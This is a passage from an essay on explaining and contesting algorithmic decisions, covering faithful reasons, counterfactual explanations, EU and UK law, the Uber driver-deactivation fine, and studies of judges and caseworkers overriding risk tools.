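The evidence supports much of the factual claim behind the charge, but that doesn't mean the standards should be the same. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard with the example of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed in 2018, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had sent the wrong angle to an automatic system, which pushed the plane's nose down. In everyday terms, the system acted on a false belief that the nose was too high, but investigators also needed to know that the design let a single faulty sensor force the nose down.

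Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that we should make important decisions as transparent as we reasonably can, and that we can often inspect a machine's design when we can't inspect a brain's. We can also redesign the machine, which makes us more responsible for what it does. This is a good argument for giving engineers and auditors access to a system. It is a weaker argument for giving Ana access, because she would learn little from a diagram of the lender's network.

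They also point out that some models rely on combinations of inputs that match no human concept, such as the seventh power of one pixel's value divided by the cube of another's. An explanation of such a model's reasons in ordinary language can only be approximate, and nobody can check its accuracy by comparing it with the real reasons. Requiring lenders to give such explanations anyway would encourage them to make up appealing but false reasons.

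### Keeping to a reason

Peters replies to the charge by arguing that giving a reason affects what people do afterwards. Suppose a recruiter rejects an applicant for lack of experience. If she then hires someone with even less experience, her colleagues will call her inconsistent. People expect this criticism, so they try to act on the reasons they have given. A reason that was false when the recruiter gave it can therefore become a true account of how she makes later decisions. LIME's explanations can't become true in this way, because they have no effect on the model. Peters argues that if they did constrain the model, they would remove the complexity that makes it accurate.

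Peters finds support in a later version of the conjuring trick. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues had 140 people rate political statements on a tablet, which then moved two of their answers to the opposite side of the scale. One group only had to confirm the displayed answers, while the other also had to explain them. Participants corrected about half of the false answers. A week later, both groups' views had shifted towards the false answers, and those who had given explanations had shifted considerably more. A second experiment with 232 people had the same result.

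This is good evidence that giving reasons affects people's later views for at least a week, though it concerned opinions about policies, not decisions about applicants. It is also slightly alarming, because the participants came to hold views that the experimenters had chosen for them. Suppose an officer refuses Ana a loan because of her accent but sincerely blames her short time in her job. The reason in her letter is false. If the officer then applies the same standard to everyone, later applicants will be told the real reason for their decisions, but some of them will lose loans because of a rule that began as an excuse for refusing Ana.

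Peters also infers that people's reasons are generally reliable because others rarely accuse them of inconsistency. But to make that accusation, someone has to see several decisions by the same person. Colleagues on a hiring committee may do so, but Ana sees only her own refusal. Peters more plausibly suggests that the effect is strongest where others regularly check decisions, as in medicine and the courts.

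Peters wrote about systems in which one model decides and another explains, but a language model can do both, so its reasons might bind it in this way. If it writes its reasons first, they can influence its answer, because it produces the answer from text that includes them. But unless somebody supplies a record of earlier cases, it will assess the next applicant without access to the reasons it gave for refusing Ana. Nor is it under pressure to avoid criticism from colleagues. Developers could train a model to be consistent, but it might then learn to give vague reasons that fit any decision.

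The lender could test whether the stated reasons affect the model's decisions. Suppose the model refuses 40 applicants in a week, and the stated reason is their short time in a job. Staff could change the time in the job to five years in each file and run the files again. If 35 of the refusals turned into approvals, the stated reason would usually have made the difference. If only ten did, the staff would have to find out why. Some of the other 30 applicants might have had a second problem serious enough for a refusal, in which case the stated reason could still be genuine. For applicants without such a problem, the stated reason probably wasn't the real one.

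The lender itself would then keep to the stated reason, by correcting or withdrawing a model whose decisions don't fit it. A Verfassungsblog article similarly argues that public agencies should explain AI-supported decisions to the same standard as any others. The agency then remains fully responsible for the decision, however it was made, and people can question the decision in ordinary language.

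### What follows for the four views

If stated reasons are often not the real ones, the problem is greatest for people who think institutions owe reasons. The right Vredenburgh defends can still be partly met, because a lender can publish its rule and the case for it without knowing anyone's real reasons. But Ana also needs to know how the rule applied to her, and that part of the letter may be false whether an officer or a language model writes it. If the letter gives her job as the reason when her card balance was decisive, she may waste time collecting payslips. So she needs someone to test whether the stated reason is the real one, as well as the right to be given a reason.

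The view that a proven record is enough is least affected, because it never relied on stated reasons. The evidence about humans even supports it, since it weakens the argument that officials are preferable to opaque systems because they can explain their decisions. But defenders of this view have to be careful about using explanations to look for hidden faults. Doctors could have spotted the odd treatment of asthma in a readable model, but an unfaithful explanation of an opaque model might not have mentioned asthma.

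For people who hold that the decision itself must be justified, an unfaithful reason can still be a good one, and Justifiable AI doesn't require faithful reasons. The survey in the park is a bigger problem for them. Half of the participants argued for the opposite of a view they had stated minutes earlier, so an official might be able to write a sincere defence of either decision about Ana. A defence would then be weak evidence that the decision is right. A lender would learn more by showing the defence to someone whose job was to find fault with it.

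The view that a person must judge each case doesn't require that person to know their real reasons. Like Ursula, a caseworker may be good at seeing what matters and bad at explaining it. But she also has to combine her judgement with the system's, and a false reason can mislead her when she does. If she asks a language model whether its 30% estimate takes account of the grandmother, and it wrongly answers that it doesn't, she will halve the odds to allow for the grandmother and cancel the visit. Without that answer, she would have been too unsure to cancel.

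## Do reasons let people overturn a wrong decision?

Suppose the lender has tested its explanations and correctly tells Ana in a letter that it would have approved her loan if her income had been 10% higher. She now knows one way to get a loan next year. But she believes she could have repaid this one, and the letter doesn't help her argue that. Even a model that works perfectly refuses people just below the threshold and approves slightly richer ones, so Ana could receive the same letter whether her refusal was correct or mistaken.

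The letter gives a counterfactual explanation, which describes how the output would have changed if some inputs had been different. Huang and Grote call this the standard way in machine learning to help people understand decisions about them. It is easy to produce, because the lender only has to run the model on altered files, and anyone can understand it. The researchers who popularized the method in 2017 also expected it to help people contest decisions.

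### Three decisions about Ana

To work out what Ana would have to show, Freiesleben and colleagues separate three decisions. They write 1 for lending and 0 for refusing.

The *normatively correct* decision is the one the lender would make if it could see the future. If *y* is 1 when Ana would repay and 0 when she would default, then

*d*\* = *y*.

"Normatively" refers here only to the lender's own aim of lending to people who will repay. It doesn't imply that the aim is morally right.

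The *epistemically correct* decision is what the lender's rule requires, given the true facts about her:

*d*(*x*) = 1 if *p*(*x*) > *τ*, and 0 otherwise.

As before, *x* is her true details, *p*(*x*) her chance of repaying and *τ* the 60% threshold.

The *actual* decision uses what the lender has in place of the truth:

*d̂*(*x̃*) = 1 if *p̂*(*x̃*) > *τ*, and 0 otherwise.

Here *p̂* is the model's estimate and *x̃* is the set of details on file. For Ana the estimate is 0.58, so the actual decision is 0.

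A rejected loan applicant can contest the refusal on normative grounds if it differs from *d*\*, the right decision given whether she would in fact have repaid, and on epistemic grounds if it differs from *d*(*x*), the right decision given the evidence available at the time. She can almost never establish the normative grounds, because nobody can observe whether she would have repaid a loan she never received. For example, an applicant with terrible prospects who later wins the lottery would have repaid, but no evidence available at the time could have shown that. The epistemic grounds are more promising, because the model's estimate or the file may be wrong in a way that she can demonstrate.

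Freiesleben and colleagues hold the lender to its own rule because people settle most such disputes by negotiation rather than in court. A lender that stands by its rule has no good answer to someone who shows that it broke the rule. But this approach doesn't help Ana object to the rule itself, for example by arguing that the threshold ignores what she loses. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that people can also contest decisions on ethical grounds, but leave those grounds aside.

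### An error somewhere nearby

People usually judge an explanation by rules of thumb. With loans, for example, they expect very similar applicants to get the same answer, a higher income to help, and a bigger loan to be harder to get. When an explanation conflicts with one of these rules, it seems to expose a mistake.

Freiesleben and colleagues produced a conflict of this kind when they trained a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of simple tests, on German credit records. The tree refused an applicant who requested 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME's explanation also indicated that asking for more improved this applicant's chances.

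The model has clearly gone wrong somewhere, but the decision to refuse this applicant may still be right. If the two requests deserve the same answer, one of the decisions is mistaken, and it could be the approval. In one of the paper's counterexamples, with the numbers slightly changed, the threshold is 50% and the model doubles everyone's true chance of repaying. An applicant with a true chance of 20% scores 40%, and the lender rightly refuses. A similar applicant with a true chance of 26% scores 52%, and the lender wrongly approves. The explanation reveals a real error, which is the approval of the second applicant.

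Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even when the rule of thumb is correct, a conflict with a counterfactual explanation shows only that the model's decision is wrong in some case similar to the applicant's. A conflict with LIME shows only that the model's estimate is inaccurate for someone similar, which may not change any decision. They get a similar result for Anchors, a method that looks for a few facts that are enough to determine the model's decision in similar cases. For one refused applicant, those facts were the state of a current account and a loan lasting more than 31 months. Someone who thinks good savings should be enough for such a loan would disagree with the model, but the disagreement would again show only an error in some similar case.

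The rules of thumb can fail too. A lender may have to refuse a 17-year-old and approve an otherwise identical 18-year-old, because only the 18-year-old can legally sign. Every threshold also separates some nearly identical cases, such as an applicant at 59.9% and one at 60.1%.

The decision tree that preferred the larger loan was a poor model. It was correct for 68% of the applicants in the test, while approving everybody would have been correct for 70%. We learn little about an applicant by finding an error nearby, because a model this bad has errors near almost everyone. But the same explanation would be very useful to an auditor, who wants to know whether the lender should be using the model at all.

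### Evidence that can reverse a refusal

The debt Ana has cleared is much better evidence. If she proves she has paid it and her corrected score is 63%, the lender could defend the refusal only by questioning the model it relies on. She needs to see her file and have someone run the model on the corrected version. If the corrected score were 59%, the refusal would stand despite the mistake in the file.

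A counterfactual explanation is an inefficient way to find errors in the data behind a decision. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records show too high a ratio of debt to income. The recorded figure may be out of date or mistyped. If the bank told her that it would have approved a ratio below 35%, and her actual ratio was 30%, she would see the error at once. But the bank might just as truthfully tell her that a larger deposit would have been enough, which wouldn't reveal the error. Huang and Grote conclude that the bank should check its records with her, which requires no explanation of the model.

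Evidence that the model never had can also reverse a decision. A student accused of cheating can show the professor early drafts, and a sensible professor will look at them. Ana can likewise produce the letter confirming her permanent job. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if predictions make the best possible use of the available information, adding information never increases the expected number of wrong decisions.

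The further she was below the 60% threshold, the stronger the letter has to be. Her 58% chance of repaying gives odds of 58 to 42, or about 1.38, and the threshold is odds of 1.5, so the letter has to raise her odds by only about 9%. It does so if applicants who would repay are at least 1.09 times as likely to have such a letter as applicants who would default. Someone with a 30% chance of repaying would need evidence that is 3.5 times as likely among applicants who would repay as among those who would default.

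The lender has no model for how much weight to give a letter, so Ana has to argue for a figure, and the two sides may end up negotiating. The lender might also give the letter too much weight, because the score may already reflect the new job, just as the risk score may already have reflected the grandmother. Applicants also send in only evidence that helps them, so a lender that takes every letter at face value will lend too often. The proof, by contrast, assumes that the extra information is available for everyone.

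Freiesleben and colleagues also propose a less familiar kind of evidence, predictive multiplicity, which occurs when models with the same overall accuracy give different predictions for the same person. This can happen because developers make many choices that the data don't settle, some of them arbitrary, such as the random numbers that start the training. If another equally accurate model gives Ana 63%, the lender could have used it with equal justification, and would then have lent to her.

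A single such model proves little, because someone who trained enough models could probably find one that approved almost anybody near the threshold. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want the lender to draw its comparison models at random, without looking at the applicant's details. Say it trains 100, and 70 refuse Ana while 30 approve her. If refusing her is epistemically correct, 30 of the models are wrong about her, and if lending is correct, 70 are. Either way, a lender that picked one of them at random had at least a 30% chance of getting her case wrong. In general,

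chance of error ≥ the smaller of the share that approve and the share that refuse.

The lender has to train enough models to detect disagreement over Ana. If models in general split evenly over her but the lender trains only two, those two will agree half the time, and the lender will miss the disagreement.

The 30% is the chance that the lender's way of choosing a model leads to a mistake about Ana, not the chance that her refusal is a mistake. If refusing her was correct, the 30 mistaken models are the ones that would have approved her, and the lender used none of them. Since 70 of the 100 models would refuse her, the evidence still favours the refusal. Her case would be much stronger if 70 would have approved her, because the lender would then have happened to pick one of the 30 that refused her. If the models split evenly, neither side has a reason to insist on the model's verdict, and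 it makes sense to look at other evidence, such as the letter.

### Letting people question the model

Huang and Grote argue that information makes a decision contestable if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to start a review, even if it isn't enough to reverse the decision.

Counterfactual explanations do best by this standard in cases of discrimination. If an employer's model would have given Kenji an interview had he been white, he has a complaint, whether or not he was a strong candidate. Perhaps one more year of experience would also have got him the interview, and is the smaller change. Huang and Grote argue that he can still rely on the counterfactual about race, because it doesn't have to give the main reason for the rejection.

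Checking thoroughly for discrimination takes many counterfactuals. A model might reject a woman of colour, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. If each protected characteristic has just one alternative, there are three combinations to test for two characteristics, seven for three, and 1,023 for ten. Even if none of them changes the decision, the model could still be discriminating, because changing the race on a file doesn't change the postcode, and in a segregated city the postcode may reveal the race.

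The same explanation can also help one person and not another. Kyle Behm, whom employers rejected after personality tests, could have used an explanation that a better result would have got him an interview. But he would also have needed to show that his bipolar disorder had lowered the result and was irrelevant to the work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support this. An applicant with the same result but worse reports would have had a weaker case.

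Huang and Grote's other main example is Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates as at high risk of chronic fatigue. The model would have rated his risk lower if he were not vegan. That is a reasonable pattern, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron and a shortage of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. If the model is right about 95% of patients, he has good grounds to think he is among the other 5%.

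Yaojun's diagnosis, not the explanation, casts doubt on the prediction, but he learned from the explanation that the diagnosis was relevant. Freiesleben and colleagues are right that explanations are weak evidence of a mistake, but people can still use them to work out which evidence to look for. Someone who doesn't know why a model rated them badly may never think to mention the fact that casts doubt on the rating.

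No single explanation will do this for everybody, so Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions. With five questions, Ana might test removing the cleared debt, making her job permanent, changing her postcode, and changing her age, and then test the changes that made the most difference together. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend something similar so that people can test corrections to their files.

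Each extra question improves her chances, but unlimited questions would let someone reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information from its answers. Knowledge of the model also helps people game it, and Huang and Grote point out that already privileged people are best placed to do so. People also often don't know what to ask. A patient with unexplained headaches knows their own habits but can't tell which of them matters until a doctor asks. Huang and Grote, like Vredenburgh, would therefore pay for case workers. They present this as a practical suggestion and leave open how much cost is tolerable.

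### A true explanation that suits the lender

A lender may choose even a faithful explanation for its own benefit. Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh call this "explanation hacking". Huang and Grote explain that a decision-maker can pick, from the many counterfactuals true of a decision, those that serve its own interests. Ana's lender could tell her that a lower card balance would have got her the loan, and then offer to move the balance to one of its own cards. It could leave out that removing an old debt from her file would also have been enough. The tests of faithfulness described earlier would not catch this, because everything in the letter is true.

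Sullivan and Kasirzadeh would require the institution to give the explanation that best helps the person understand why it decided as it did. Huang and Grote object that this would not be enough for Kenji, since race may have changed the outcome without being the best explanation of the rejection. Letting people choose the questions gives the institution less freedom to choose which explanation it gives, but someone independent would still have to check that the answers came from the model that made the decision.

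### What European law provides

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions like Ana's mainly in Articles 15 and 22. Article 15 gives people a right to see the data an institution holds on them and, if the institution makes significant, fully automated decisions, to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 generally allows such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the institution relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

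Since the 2023 SCHUFA judgment, a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Article 22 would therefore probably still cover Ana's case even if an officer makes the final decision, when that officer nearly always follows the recommendation on the screen.

The EU Court explained what Article 15 requires in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would satisfy this requirement. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must disclose the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests.

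The words "actually applied" are valuable because they rule out an attractive reason made up afterwards. But the court also suggested that it might be enough to give people a counterfactual explanation, which tells them how far different data would have changed the result. On Freiesleben and colleagues' analysis, this kind of explanation can't show that a refusal was wrong, even though the court wanted explanations to help people contest decisions.

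Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR, read generously, already entitles people to better evidence. The argument is stronger for some kinds than for others:

| What would help Ana reverse the refusal | Her claim under the GDPR |
|---|---|
| Seeing and correcting her file | Clear. She has a right to both. |
| Testing the model on corrected details | Arguable. The lender may have to explain how different data would have changed the result, but no article expressly lets her choose the data. |
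| Submitting the letter about her job | Good if the decision was fully automated, since she may then express her point of view. The GDPR doesn't specify how much weight the lender must give the letter. |
| Learning how equally good models would score her | Weak. It depends mainly on a recital about reducing errors, and recitals are not binding by themselves. |

The last claim also fits badly with the 2025 judgment, because a model that the lender never used is not part of the procedure it actually applied. But the strongest right in the table covers the simplest and most convincing evidence, so Ana could correct the record of her cleared debt without any theory of explanation.

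The EU's AI Act adds two rules for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's credit. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret an output, disregard it or stop the system. If a decision based on such a system significantly and adversely affects someone, Article 86 gives them the right to ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. agentliability-eu's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that this right applies even when a person was involved in the decision, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR.

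The two articles now apply from different dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, amended the timetable. According to the National Law Review, the duties for high-risk systems used in areas such as employment and credit moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those duties include Article 14. The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* doesn't postpone Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026. However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the main rules for classifying systems as high-risk were also postponed. A lender could therefore dispute whether anyone can use Article 86 before December 2027.

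Together, these laws leave a gap. If a loan officer uses a model but genuinely considers Ana's case, Article 86 may give Ana an explanation but not a right to have the refusal reconsidered. The GDPR gives her a right to contest the decision only if it was fully automated, even though a mistaken entry in her file would do the same harm in either case.

In the United Kingdom, new rules under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 have been in force since February 2026. They drop the general ban on significant automated decisions, meaning those in which no human had a meaningful part, though stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Institutions must tell people about the decisions, let them put their case and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention on request. For Ana, losing the ban may matter little, because she needs a way to reverse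 a mistake and the new rules keep that. A ban is more valuable to people who never find out about a mistake.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a change in a similar direction. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, the proposal would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. An institution could automate a decision even if a person could have made it.

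### Uber's deactivated drivers

The largest fine yet under Article 22 concerned drivers whose accounts Uber's software had closed. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems monitored its European drivers' behaviour and customer ratings. The systems temporarily deactivated accounts for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently deactivated accounts whose ratings stayed low, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary published by the EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities. Drivers could earn nothing through Uber while their accounts were closed.

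Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, describes two of the signs of fraud. The software looked for drivers who seemed to have taken needless detours to raise the fare or accepted trips they didn't mean to complete. Both signs depend on the driver's intentions, which the system had to infer from trip records.

The case began in France, where the human rights organisation Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained on behalf of 171 drivers. The French regulator, CNIL, dates the complaint to 2020 in its statement *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. Earlier stages of the dispute had led to fines of €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in 2024 for sending their data outside the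 EU.

In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000. It found that the deactivations of drivers' accounts were fully automated because, in the CNIL's words, there was a "complete absence of human intervention". It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. According to PPC Land, the regulator reasoned that a message saying an account was closed did not meet Uber's duty to inform drivers. Monique Verdier, the regulator's deputy chair, said that a human should have looked at the decisions first.

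The two sides disagree about how far drivers could challenge Uber's decisions. PersonalData.IO, a Swiss association that helped the drivers obtain their data, states in *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026) that deactivation came without warning or any chance to appeal. Uber told Reuters that its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute suspensions. It said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and denied that it had ever automated permanent deactivations. It also called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud, so it is a poor measure of how many drivers the systems affected.

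The regulator based the fine on Uber's turnover, which was about €44.5 billion in 2025. The legal maximum is 4% of turnover, or about €1.78 billion, so the fine was a little under half the maximum. The EDPB reports that Uber has stopped the violations and has appealed, and that no court has made a final ruling.

The findings concern Uber's procedure and don't establish which drivers were honest. A driver who had cheated passengers suffered the same breach as one who had not. An honest driver would have needed the kinds of evidence that would help Ana. A driver flagged for a needless detour could have shown that the usual road was closed, a fact the system may not have had. A driver with low ratings could have shown that some of them were for another driver's trips. Learning that a shorter route would have kept the account open would not have helped.

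To find such evidence, drivers need to know which trip or rating led to the deactivation, and they may have to sue the company to get information. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023) reports that, in a separate case, an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for a lack of transparency to drivers it had dismissed by automated means, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply.

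Nearly two in five residents of the Netherlands also didn't know they had the right to ask for a person to review a decision, according to a survey by the Dutch regulator reported by PPC Land. In draft guidance from 2025, the regulator argued that a reviewer must have real authority to overrule the system and must use it when necessary. The driver who avoided a closed road would need a reviewer who can see the trip record, accept proof of the closure and reopen the account before the driver has lost much income.

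## Do human overrides make decisions better?

The power to overrule Uber's software helps honest drivers only if reviewers use it in the right cases. A careless reviewer could reopen a cheating driver's account and leave an honest driver's closed. Researchers have studied how well people choose when to override in courts, child-protection hotlines and universities. The most discouraging results come from bail judges.

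### Outcomes nobody sees

At an American bail hearing, a judge decides whether to release someone awaiting trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, who handled 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 18% of its recommendations. They released 54% of the people it recommended detaining, and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

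A judge may override the algorithm just because she is more lenient or stricter than its designers. To separate skill from leniency, Angelova and colleagues compared the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released with the rate if the algorithm had released the same share. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of those 80 commit misconduct. If only 11 of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have committed misconduct, her choice of whom to release led to three more cases than the algorithm's would have.

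Nobody can observe the 11, because some of the 80 lowest-scoring defendants are people the judge detained, who had no chance to miss a court date or commit a new crime. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it is also why Ana's lender can't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It would be risky to assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same score, because the judge may have detained them for something the score left out, such as a threat to a witness.

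Angelova and colleagues got around the problem by comparing judges. The city's judges work in shifts, so defendants are assigned to them largely by chance, and strict and lenient judges see similar people. Suppose some judges release 80% of defendants with low scores, and 10% of those released commit misconduct; other judges release 90%, and 11% of those released commit misconduct. A straight line through these points reaches 12% at a release rate of 100%, so about 12% would commit misconduct if the algorithm released the whole group. Repeating this for different cut-offs shows how the algorithm would have done at each judge's release rate. The method depends on extending the line correctly, but many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the line doesn't have to extend far.

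### What set the better judges apart

The people the judges released had a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher than the people the algorithm would have released. The judges released about 830 of every 1,000 defendants, so their overrides led to about 20 extra cases of misconduct per 1,000. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 69% did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release.

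The comparison with chance is much less certain than the comparison with the algorithm. Allowing for sampling error, anywhere from about 41% to 97% of judges could have done worse than chance, while probably at least 78% did worse than the algorithm. The result for the algorithm also held when the researchers counted only missed court dates, counted only new crimes, or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society.

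The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the rest and used the information in its score in nearly the same way. They differed in how they used facts the algorithm did not include, which they found in a short report on each defendant. Weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to warnings such as a threat to a victim, which predicted more. In a survey, the weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges said they gave more to mental health, drug use and money.

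Weaker judges also overreacted to shocking cases. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate hardly changed after such cases. A model that imitated the weaker judges' usual decisions, using only the algorithm's inputs, did better than the judges themselves, which means that departing from their usual practice made their decisions worse.

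A court that wanted to let only the better judges override the algorithm would have trouble identifying them. Judges' past performance predicted their later performance, but the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to pick out the better ones reliably. Years of experience and political party didn't help either. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, but a court could infer little about any particular judge from that.

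These results count against the view that people will improve on a score just because they are free to use their own judgement. However, they are a poor test of what a judge could learn by talking to a defendant, because judges in this city usually decided from the report before the hearing. Hearings typically lasted less than five minutes, and judges rarely asked the defendant anything.

### A trial in Wisconsin

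*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports interim results from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In 1,891 cases, a judge either released the defendant on a signature or required cash bail, a deposit the defendant must pay to go free. In a random half of the cases, the judge saw scores and a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a risk tool.

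Randomisation deals with the unseen outcomes more simply. Imagine 1,000 cases in each half of such a trial, with these results:

| | Judge without the tool | Judge with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Released on a signature, then misbehaved | 160 | 150 |
| Released on a signature, then behaved | 580 | 600 |
| Had to post cash bail | 260 | 250 |

Nobody knows how many of the people who had to post bail would have behaved without it. But cases were assigned to the two halves at random, so about the same number of people in each half would have behaved if released on a signature. If that number is 800, the judge required bail needlessly from 220 people without the tool and from 200 with it. If it is 780, the figures are 200 and 180. Either way, the tool prevented 20 needless demands for bail and ten wrong releases.

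In the real trial, seeing the tool's recommendation made no significant difference to the judge's error rate. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report that judges who saw the tool's advice followed it 70% of the time. But in Ben-Michael and colleagues' data, the judge's decision matched the tool's recommendation in 70% of cases even when the judge hadn't seen it. Seeing it raised the figure to 75.5%, so most of the agreement can't be attributed to the judge following the tool's advice.

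The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the tool had decided alone. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge required it in about 25%, and following it would have led to more needless bail. Whether the tool's decisions would have been worse overall depends on how one weighs the errors. For violent crime, the judge clearly did better if needless bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as wrongly releasing someone who goes on to commit such a crime, which means the release is at most about three times as bad as the bail. Many people would think it is far worse than that, and for them the trial doesn't settle whether the judge or the tool decides better.

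The judge in Wisconsin did better than the tool, while most judges in the other city did worse than theirs. One likely reason for the difference is that the Wisconsin comparison includes the tool's strictness. Most defendants would have behaved without bail, so a strict rule requires it needlessly from many of them, even if the tool ranks people by risk as well as the judge does. Angelova and colleagues removed differences in strictness before comparing judges with the algorithm. A court that likes its tool's ranking but finds the tool too harsh could change the cut-off instead of relying on judges to override it.

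### When the score is wrong

Staff at the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has used county records to give them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child will be taken from home or that someone will report the family again. If the predicted risk of removal is high enough, staff need a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

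For a time, a fault made the tool treat some recorded facts as absent, so it showed staff the wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated the correct scores. Among families shown with a score between 11 and 15, staff referred for investigation almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. Investigators opened a case for more than half of the referred families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the other referred families. Staff therefore seem to have noticed real problems that the faulty score had missed.

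Staff were worse at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the cases in which the screen showed that they needed approval to skip an investigation, and 57% of those in which it showed this only because of the fault.

These results are encouraging, partly because staff made the decisions about real children and didn't know that anyone would later check for a fault. But they could see the correct records on another system. Using correct data to resist a faulty score is easier than improving on a score that works properly, which most of the bail judges failed to do. De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that these staff had learned to make decisions before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), another study of hotline screening, found that newer workers followed the score more closely than senior workers did. An agency might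 therefore lose its ability to catch errors as experienced staff leave.

Staff at the same hotline also narrowed the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated, from 20% if the tool had decided alone to 9%. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the staff's decisions with the tool's, and *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures.

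Rittenhouse (2026) found that introducing the tool reduced racial disparities, both in decisions to investigate and in removals from home. This is compatible with the finding by Cheng and colleagues, who compared staff using the tool with the tool alone, while Rittenhouse compared them with staff before they had it. Together, the studies suggest that racial disparities were smaller when staff used the tool than with either staff or the tool alone. A smaller disparity isn't necessarily fairer, since it could mean that the agency was missing Black children who needed help, but Rittenhouse's analysis of both kinds of error suggests that this didn't happen when the county introduced the tool.

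### Advisers and admissions officers

Universities use algorithms to find students who may drop out, but an adviser decides what to do for each one. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) examines a trial at Georgia State University in which 520 students got intensive advising supported by algorithmic warnings and 517 got ordinary advising. After six years, the first group's graduation rate was 7% higher. The researchers wanted to know whether the advisers had contributed something an algorithm could not.

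Schechtman and colleagues looked at the help advisers recorded giving, such as sending a student to career counselling. If advisers had used only data available to an algorithm, then among students with the same data, those who got a particular kind of help should have differed from the rest only by chance, apart from any effect of the help itself. For five kinds of help, students' later results were linked to whether they had received it. The researchers estimate that about two-thirds of the advisers' actions could have drawn on context an algorithm lacked. The advisers' notes support this, since they mention money troubles, career plans and personal circumstances.

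The test can't prove that advisers chose well. Suppose that students sent to career counselling later got better grades than others with the same data. The adviser may have seen who would benefit, but the counselling might have helped anyone, or the adviser might have sent students who were already highly motivated. Schechtman and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that expert choices must pass their test but other choices could pass it too.

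Lee and colleagues ran an experiment at a selective American university, where admissions officers read each application alongside a score from 1 to 10. The researchers built two models of similar accuracy, which gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants, and chose at random which model's score to show. When the models disagreed, applicants whose higher score was shown were 0.42 percentage points more likely to be admitted than those whose lower score was shown, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

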